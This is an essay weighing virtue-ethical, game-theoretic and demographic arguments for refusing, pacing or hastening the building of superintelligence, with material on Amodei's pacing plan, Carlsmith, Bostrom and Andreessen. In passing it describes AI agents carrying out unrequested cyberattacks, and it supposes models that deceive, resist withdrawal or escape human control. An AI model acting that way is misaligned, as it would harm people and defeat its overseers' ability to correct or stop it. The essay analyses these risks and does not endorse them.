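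Leo's deepest reason is that people find fulfilment beyond their own nature through God's grace, not through technology. A non-believer won't accept that, but she might still accept much of what he writes about limits. Whether a pope's judgement should carry any authority for her is a separate question.

### Sandel on mastery

In his book on genetic enhancement, *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel defended a similar idea without relying on God. Suppose parents choose their child's height and musical talent, and the procedure is safe. Sandel thinks something is still wrong, because the parents show a drive for mastery and treat their child as a product when they should receive the child as a gift. He thinks they lack what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden". The gift doesn't need a divine giver, since calling a singer's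 voice a gift can simply mean that she didn't make it herself.

Sandel also argues that people who know their talents are partly luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. He predicts that this reason would weaken if parents bought their children's talents, and that parents would be blamed for every trait they chose or failed to choose.

Sandel's argument about enhancement fits the motives of some AI developers, since a company that promises to abolish disease, ageing and scarcity seems to treat the given world as raw material. The argument fits the systems they build less well. Parents who are open to the unbidden accept a child they didn't design. A superintelligence would also be unbidden, because developers don't choose such systems' traits in detail, but nobody should welcome whatever training produces the way parents welcome a child.

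The philosopher Frances Kamm raised a more general difficulty in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). She argued that people usually want mastery for the sake of something else, such as health, and that a bad attitude in the person who acts doesn't make the act wrong. Developers could be arrogant and still do what a humble person would do, like the vain engineer who stopped a dangerous training run. Anyone who uses Sandel's argument to support a ban has to show that a person with no desire for mastery would refuse to build superintelligence, which seems doubtful if building it were a safe way to cure the sick.

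### A decider for the world

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, treats humility as a way of making decisions. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he describes it as uncertainty about one's own views, openness to evidence and respect for people who disagree. His example is a professor teaching Kant. She knows far more than her students and could out-argue any of them, but she accepts that one of them may be right about a passage.

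He complains that standard consequentialist ethics implicitly makes everyone "a decider for the world". On that view, a person who calculates that outcome A is better than outcome B should bring about A. If one person can bring about A alone, someone who favours it can impose it on 99 others who think B is better. A cautious person would often refrain from doing what she thinks best when it would be disruptive. She would take a small step, see how others react, and seek their support before going on.

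Schwitzgebel wrote this about how to design AI systems, and he doesn't conclude that people should never build superintelligence. He sees a significant chance that it would cause human extinction, but thinks developers should aim for a humble kind. He allows that such systems might be humanity's worthy descendants, an idea Leo XIV rejects. Schwitzgebel's reasoning applies to human developers, though, and has some simple mathematics behind it.

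Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten companies can each release a system that would in fact be disastrous. Each company studies the system carefully, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

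0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The chance that at least one company releases the system is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

So there is a 65 per cent chance of disaster, even though every company is careful and has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly. To bring the group's risk to 10 per cent, each company would have to cut its error rate to about 1 per cent.

Real companies' mistakes aren't fully independent, because their researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers. If the companies were always wrong together, the risk would stay at 10 per cent. Competition raises the risk, because a company that expects a rival to go ahead has less reason to hold back. The 65 per cent figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly the risk can grow with the number of actors.

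Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement even when their own calculation favours acting. Suppose each of the ten companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether the system is safe. If release required at least six of them to judge it safe, the chance of releasing a dangerous system would fall to about 1 in 6,800. But if release required unanimity, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one company vetoed a safe system. The argument therefore supports deciding together, but not giving every worried person a veto.

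A consequentialist can make these calculations too, so Schwitzgebel's criticism applies mainly to people who calculate as if nobody else were calculating. Humility is still useful because every company can read about the curse and assume it is among the nine that judged correctly.

### Two scientists who left

Virtue ethicists who start from exemplars would look at how admirable people have behaved in similar situations. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In a 1985 article, excerpted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he explained that he had wanted the bomb only to deter Germany from using one. A biography, *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he was unhappy in the work and doubted that his presence was justified, but couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944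 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post on the history of the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, he came under suspicion of spying, his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, and he wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

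Most of Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project had also feared a German bomb, but they carried on after the danger had passed. Rotblat noticed that his reason for building the bomb had gone, and he left, which is a good example of practical wisdom. One act wouldn't be enough to establish his character, but he spent much of the rest of his life working against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

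Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic days before Amodei's essay on pacing, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation post, quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He thought that trying to make superintelligence safe at such speed would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better path existed. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they must do it themselves. If several companies reason this way, the unilateralist's curse applies to them.

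Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what the race would push it to do later. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) suspects from the timing that the resignation and the essay were part of a coordinated front. The lost shares count against that suspicion because they are evidence that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger. His public record is also only a few months long, compared with Rotblat's sixty years.

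The two cases also differ because Rotblat's reason for building disappeared when Germany gave up on the bomb. Anthropic's rivals haven't given up, so Coxon had to judge that their existence was never a good enough reason. Some of his former colleagues share his fears but judge differently. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

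Someone who admires Coxon will see humility in leaving, while someone who admires Hubinger may see courage in staying to work on the problem. Their examples can't settle which of them was right, but they show that some insiders who understand the technology share the fear, which matters more for policy than where either man chose to work.

### From a refusal to a law

A person who refuses to take part in something hasn't shown that the law should forbid it. A conscientious objector can refuse to fight without believing that his country should have no army. Rotblat was willing to work on the bomb while he thought Germany might get one, so his refusal can't support the view that nobody should ever build dangerous things. Justifying a ban requires further reasons to think that the activity endangers people who haven't accepted the risk, that a ban would reduce the danger, and that a milder law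 wouldn't do as well.

Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb from being built. According to Portside, after Hiroshima he set out to educate the public and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. That campaign had to rely on arguments about the weapons.

Coxon made a similar move much faster. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses his view that companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He wrote that agreements between American companies on pacing had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". When Amodei called for a slowdown, Coxon welcomed it as "a substantial step", according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). So he didn't think his own refusal committed him to supporting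 a permanent ban.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), published the week Coxon resigned, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Coxon was due to testify in October to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). But wanting to act urgently doesn't settle which policy to adopt, and Fortune (2026) complained that doomsday posts of this kind leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

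The refusals fairly directly support a modest law that would let the people closest to a dangerous project say when it is no longer justified, since they may be the first to see this. Rotblat had to leave in silence, so his colleagues could not weigh his reasons while the work was going on.

The unilateralist's curse supports a broader law. A law can replace ten separate decisions with one, but only for the companies it covers. Suppose a ban stops eight of the ten companies in the earlier example. The chance that at least one of the other two goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 per cent. That is far lower than the 65 per cent with all ten free to decide, but it is still a high chance of disaster, and the two companies outside the law might be less careful than the eight it covers.

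### Vaccines and IVF

Appeals to humility have a poor record in medicine. In 1722 Edmund Massey, an English clergyman, preached against smallpox inoculation, arguing that God sends diseases to test or punish people. In 1971 the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be an unethical experiment on the child it produced. The first IVF child was born healthy in 1978, and more than ten million have followed. If being humble would have meant forgoing inoculation and IVF, people have good reason to distrust humility as a guide to AI.

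Neither Leo XIV nor Sandel opposes medicine. Leo XIV writes that technology has the power to heal (paragraph 9) and that it is right to try to relieve suffering (paragraph 118). The Catholic Church rejects IVF, but mainly because of its teaching on marriage and embryos. Sandel separates healing, which restores normal human functioning, from enhancement, which tries to go beyond it. Vaccines are hard to classify this way, since they give healthy people a resistance they didn't have before. The distinction also gives no grounds for objecting to a company that wants superintelligence to cure cancer, because curing cancer is healing.

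A better reply is that the risks of superintelligence differ from those of earlier medical experiments in reversibility, scale and consent. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796 on one boy, and the first IVF birth involved one couple. If those experiments had gone wrong, few people would have suffered, and the doctors could have stopped. If a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody might be able to stop it. It would also endanger everyone alive, and hardly anyone has agreed to that risk.

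None of these features is enough alone. Jenner tested his vaccine on an eight-year-old, and no child conceived by IVF has consented to it. The eradication of smallpox was worldwide and meant to be permanent, and it was one of the best things people have done. Superintelligence is different because it could permanently harm everyone, and some of its own builders believe the chance of that is large. Hubinger estimates a 10 per cent chance that it will kill all humans. No ethics committee would let doctors try a vaccine on a healthy volunteer if they thought it was that likely to kill her.

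Developers can answer that they also proceed in stages, testing each model before they build the next, much as doctors run small trials before large ones. This is a serious answer as long as people can withdraw a model that misbehaves, but it fails once a model can resist being withdrawn, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be.

The better reply seems to give humility only a small role. Consequentialists already care about scale and irreversibility, and deontologists about consent. A virtue ethicist can rightly say that a prudent person cares about all three, but then the danger, rather than humility, explains why building would be imprudent. Humility matters when people have to estimate the danger. No one can calculate the chance that a superintelligence would escape control, and the people who know most about it also have money, careers and reputations that depend on a low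 estimate. A humble developer would allow for that bias in herself and wouldn't let her own estimate settle the matter for everyone else.

This kind of humility gives only a conditional reason for prohibition. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, outsiders confirmed that it worked and the public agreed, a humble developer could go ahead. Sandel and Leo XIV might still object to the ambition to build superintelligence, but they would have to explain why it was worse than the ambition to eradicate smallpox.

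## The case for building at a measured pace

Supporters of pacing want developers to keep building, but slowly enough that safety research stays ahead of the first model able to resist withdrawal.

In his September essay, Amodei presents a measured pace as the prudent course between two mistakes. Refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore sought "a middle way" of building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. Amodei acknowledges that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

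There are many speeds between the two mistakes, whether or not a middle course counts as a mean in Aristotle's sense. Anthropic had been following its middle way for years when Amodei decided that the risks required "even more prudence". He mostly means caution, which is close to the everyday sense of the word. Translators of Aristotle have also used "prudence" for practical wisdom, which sometimes requires speed, as when a surgeon operates at once on a burst appendix. To show that slowing down is wise as well as cautious, Amodei has to show that it suits present circumstances.

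Amodei gives two reasons for building at a measured pace. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

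His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
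3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

In his November follow-up, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position therefore depends heavily on the belief that someone can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. For someone who thinks superintelligence cannot be made safe, reaching it more slowly gains only a few more years.

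### Why 2026 and not 2023

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine and try to correct. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

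The case for a measured pace is a claim about timing, which Aristotle counts as part of virtue. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that anyone can get angry or give money away, but that it is hard to do this to the right person, to the right extent and at the right time. In Book VI he reports a common saying that people should deliberate slowly and act quickly on what they have decided. So whether a six-month delay is wise or timid depends partly on when it happens, and a delay that might have been pointless in 2023 could be wise in 2026.

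Amodei's claim is convincing for laboratory research, since nobody could have studied how a swarm of capable agents goes wrong before such swarms existed. It is less convincing for the other uses of time. The public could have started deliberating in 2023, and governments and companies could have started preparing for a slowdown they didn't yet need. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from that year, called for developers to pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme might not have stopped anything in 2023, but the companies would have had a procedure ready in July 2026.

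The size of the slowdown also matters. If the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears is twelve months away at the present rate, halving the rate would give developers an extra year. If it is six months away, they would have to cut the rate to a third to gain one year, and to a fifth to gain two. Amodei's promise that progress "will still seem fast" fits halving the rate but is harder to reconcile with cutting it to a fifth. Halving it would return Anthropic roughly to its historical speed, if METR's estimate for October is correct.

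### How to stop and start again

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing development a good deal, then anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those scenarios.

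A company can hold back alone, either by building up a lead and using it to do safety work or by dropping out of the race. Either way it gains little if the others carry on, so Carlsmith concentrates on restraint that binds several developers at once. Such a system has to stop dangerous work, which he calls "red-lighting", let alignment research continue, and "green-light" the next step when it is safe enough. He pictures checks at each new level of capability, while others picture one long pause, and he thinks a plan with no way to restart is less likely to win support.

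He sees aircraft regulation as a workable model within one country. A company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next step is safe, to a neutral regulator, and could not legally proceed until the regulator approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any, and plane makers don't have to merge or share their secrets. An AI regulator could work the same way, so this kind of restraint needn't give any single body control of the technology.

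The regulator would also need to know when a delay had gone on long enough. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith supposes, very generously, that safe superintelligence would end all these deaths. For people now alive, another year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk of an AI takeover by more than about 0.75 percentage points. He also assumes that other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation. If superintelligence would remove that danger too, someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future should keep waiting while each further year cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

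If the first year of delay lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 15, both tests favour waiting. If the tenth year lowers it from 3 per cent to 2.8, people now alive would do better to go ahead, while someone concerned for the long future would still wait. How quickly the risk is falling matters more than how much of it remains. This counts against requiring proof of safety, or near-unanimous scientific agreement, before anyone proceeds. Carlsmith thinks the calculations support at least a few years of delay and possibly many more, but he admits they assume that governments can start and stop a slowdown rationally and without side effects.

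A slowdown done well might even bring the benefits of AI sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One catastrophe could set the field back more than careful testing would.

### The pacing statement and the White House

Staff at the leading companies had asked for help with pacing before Amodei published his essay. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

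They signed a modest statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement calls for the ability to slow development, not for a stop or a pause, and notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went much further than the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to slow it in order to survive.

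OpenAI as a company gave the statement conditional support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its view that "at some point in the future" development may speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" development so that society has time to prepare. According to Axios, he also said that the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. So by the end of July, one leading company had shown that it could pause, and hundreds of its competitors' staff had asked for a way for companies to pause together.

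Support became more explicit in September. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed it, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Nobody had yet asked these supporters to accept a particular limit, which is much harder than backing a proposal in public.

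President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). His main reason was competition with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that he and his allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was too divided to act. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

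On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord adopted the idea of outside checks from Amodei's plan, but none of its four measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

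Anthropic has since brought in its embedded evaluators, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November Amodei asked Congress for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from negligence suits. He says Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the framework.

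### Too little to matter?

Downes (2026), commenting on the September essay, doubted that the measures matched the danger it described. He quoted Anthropic's own earlier statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Embedded evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the company has to make that promise first.

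Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies take much more interest in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that recruits have this effect but considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks it doesn't justify racing for capability.

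Recruitment could plausibly spread a testing method that costs little. It is much less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and probably some recruits, so the speed limit has to come from an agreement or a law. The objection is therefore correct about what Anthropic can do alone, but it doesn't count against the five-part legislation, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

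### Rivals who don't slow down

The White House objects that China would keep going. Carlsmith doubts that such a race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

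To see what follows, suppose a government values a world led by its own country at 100, a world led by its rival at 20, a shared world at 60 and extinction at 0. If both rush, suppose each has an even chance of being first. The expected values for that government are:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country goes slowly** | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| **Own country rushes** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 8 = 29 |

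The government should rush if its rival rushes, but it does better by going slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Trust matters a great deal here, and a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat makes cheating more likely.

The result is fragile, though. If the government valued the shared world at 50, going slowly together would be worth only 45, and it would rush whatever its rival did. It would also rush if it put the risk of extinction from rushing at 5 per cent. Carlsmith points out that a government that dismisses the danger may not even want an agreement. On these figures, persuading the US and Chinese governments that the danger is real would do more to slow development than any treaty, however well designed.

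A willing government would still have to verify compliance. It can watch for large data centres, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers, but it can't easily monitor research on algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, those times would halve. But a pause would slow that research, since fewer people would be doing it with less computing. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain a pause for a few years, but not for decades, and that the early years are the most valuable for safety research.

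Restarting together would be even harder. An international body would need to see an American company's methods before approving its next step, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff were passing those methods on. Removing every secret project would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He worries most about plans for one country or coalition to gain overwhelming military power and use it to make everyone else slow down.

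If the United States is a year ahead of China, the United States would lose its lead in two years by halving its pace without an agreement while China continued at full speed. Amodei says coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China to slow it down. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is an argument for a limited slowdown while Washington seeks an agreement, but not for a slow pace that continues after the lead is gone. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit that they may be accepting some risk of permanent authoritarian rule in exchange for some safety from AI.

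### An agreement among competitors

An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly looks like a cartel, as would an agreement among the leading car makers to hold back better engines. Critics also call the demand for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed the July statement because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. However, the signatories could be sincere and still make an agreement that benefits them at other people's expense.

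Having a regulator make the decision instead of the companies would help more. A regulator of the kind Carlsmith describes could set limits publicly while the companies kept competing on price, reliability and everything else. It would also need penalties to enforce those limits. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a precedent are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

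Who gains from a limit on AI development depends on its form. A rule that slows every company's rate of improvement by the same proportion keeps the leader in front, which would suit Anthropic. A cap on the most capable model anyone may train helps companies further behind catch up, because they can continue at full speed until they reach it. Heavy testing requirements could favour large companies under either rule, since small ones can less easily afford them. State legislators who sponsored AI safety laws have urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. That would be quicker than legislation, but the companies would choose the form of the limit themselves.

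## The case for building boldly

People who want to build AI as fast as possible think that if it will cure diseases that kill people today, anyone who delays it by even a year lets some of those people die. On this view, a good person hurries for their sake and accepts the risk, and someone who hesitates is timid or doesn't care enough about the sick.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) appeals explicitly to virtue, calling the advancement of technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". He praises "ambition, aggression, persistence, relentlessness – strength", as well as bravery, courage and earned pride. He believes in "leaps into the unknown" and in what the Greeks called "eudaimonia through arete", or flourishing through excellence. To illustrate timidity, he borrows Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants only comfort and takes care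 that even his pastimes don't hurt him.

The manifesto also argues from benevolence. Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

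Andreessen has money at stake. He is a billionaire venture capitalist (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*), and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in technology companies, including AI companies. The firm also runs a political programme on behalf of "builders and innovators". a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* divides campaigners for regulation into idealists who want to protect the public and opportunists who want to protect their market share. Campaigners against regulation could be divided in the same way. His financial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason not to rely on his word about how large the danger is.

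The claim about philanthropy has a different weakness. Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that people don't owe their dinner to the butcher's benevolence, and he likes markets because they work even when people aren't well intentioned. A benevolent person cares about the people she helps, but in such a market builders can help people without caring about them. The 98 per cent is therefore evidence that building does good, but not evidence of whether the builders are good.

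Aristotle would recognise part of Andreessen's ideal. Earned pride is close to what he calls greatness of soul, the virtue of the man who is right to think himself worthy of great things. Such a man attempts few things, but great ones, would rather give help than receive it, and doesn't spare his own life in great danger. But Aristotle thinks nobody can have greatness of soul without the other virtues, including justice. He also says the great-souled man walks slowly, is seldom in a hurry and doesn't go looking for danger. Aggression and relentlessness aren't part of this description, and are closer to cleverness than to virtue.

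### The view in 2026

Andreessen still holds this view. His firm reissued a conversation about the manifesto in January 2026 (Horowitz and Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). In May, he argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, despite growing public fear, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

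In a newer version of the argument, wolajacy (2026) takes the danger more seriously. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of November, accepts that superintelligence might destroy humanity but holds that never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of that. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment. If a pause frightened investors away, they might not come back, leaving only the slow improvement in chips to drive progress. wolajacy concludes that people who want superintelligence at all should go ahead while the money is there.

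Grace (2026) had rejected this fear a few weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. Grace seems right that a pause needn't be permanent, and in wolajacy's own argument chips keep improving during the pause. But if restarting took thirty years, many people alive today would die before any benefits arrived.

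### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out in most detail what would be lost by delay. He is best known for warning about superintelligence, but in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) he already wanted people to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it could end disease and poverty and allow people to live indefinitely. He also thought that someone would eventually build it if it was feasible, so humanity would have to face the risk anyway. In his view, building it early would help with other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

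To see how this works, suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

That is a good reason to hurry if waiting wouldn't make superintelligence safer. But if the extra time let researchers cut its risk from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent, waiting would be safer overall.

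Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the question but asks only what would be best for people now alive. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking", though it is less surprising after reading the 2003 paper. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. The patient has severe heart disease and may die on the operating table, but will certainly die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe either.

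His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

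(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the assumed centuries of extra life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence under any circumstances, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths that happen in the meantime. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

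*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* measures how fast safety research shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *P* is about 19 per cent. Developers who started with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone should then launch after about eight months. If the risk started at 50 per cent, they should wait a little over nine years.

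The eight-month figure assumes that 1/40 of people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year. The true rate is about 0.75 per cent, so the assumption overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, as if a child were as likely to die next year as her grandmother. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, *P* falls to about 6 per cent, and developers who started at 20 per cent should wait roughly a decade.

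Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence usually shortens it. In his results, the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

These results leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. He says he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk and might never write it. He adds that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. In a reply titled *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom, objects to publishing the half of the analysis that favours speed and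 postponing the rest. Even people who care mainly about those now living often hope for grandchildren, and the model gives that hope no weight.

### What a year of delay costs

Carlsmith's simpler calculation assumed that safe superintelligence would end all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. If it prevented only half of them, not counting deaths that ordinary medicine and more limited AI would have prevented anyway, each year of delay would lead to 30 million additional deaths. The cures would take time to reach patients, but a year's delay would push all of them back by a year, so the number of additional deaths would eventually be the same.

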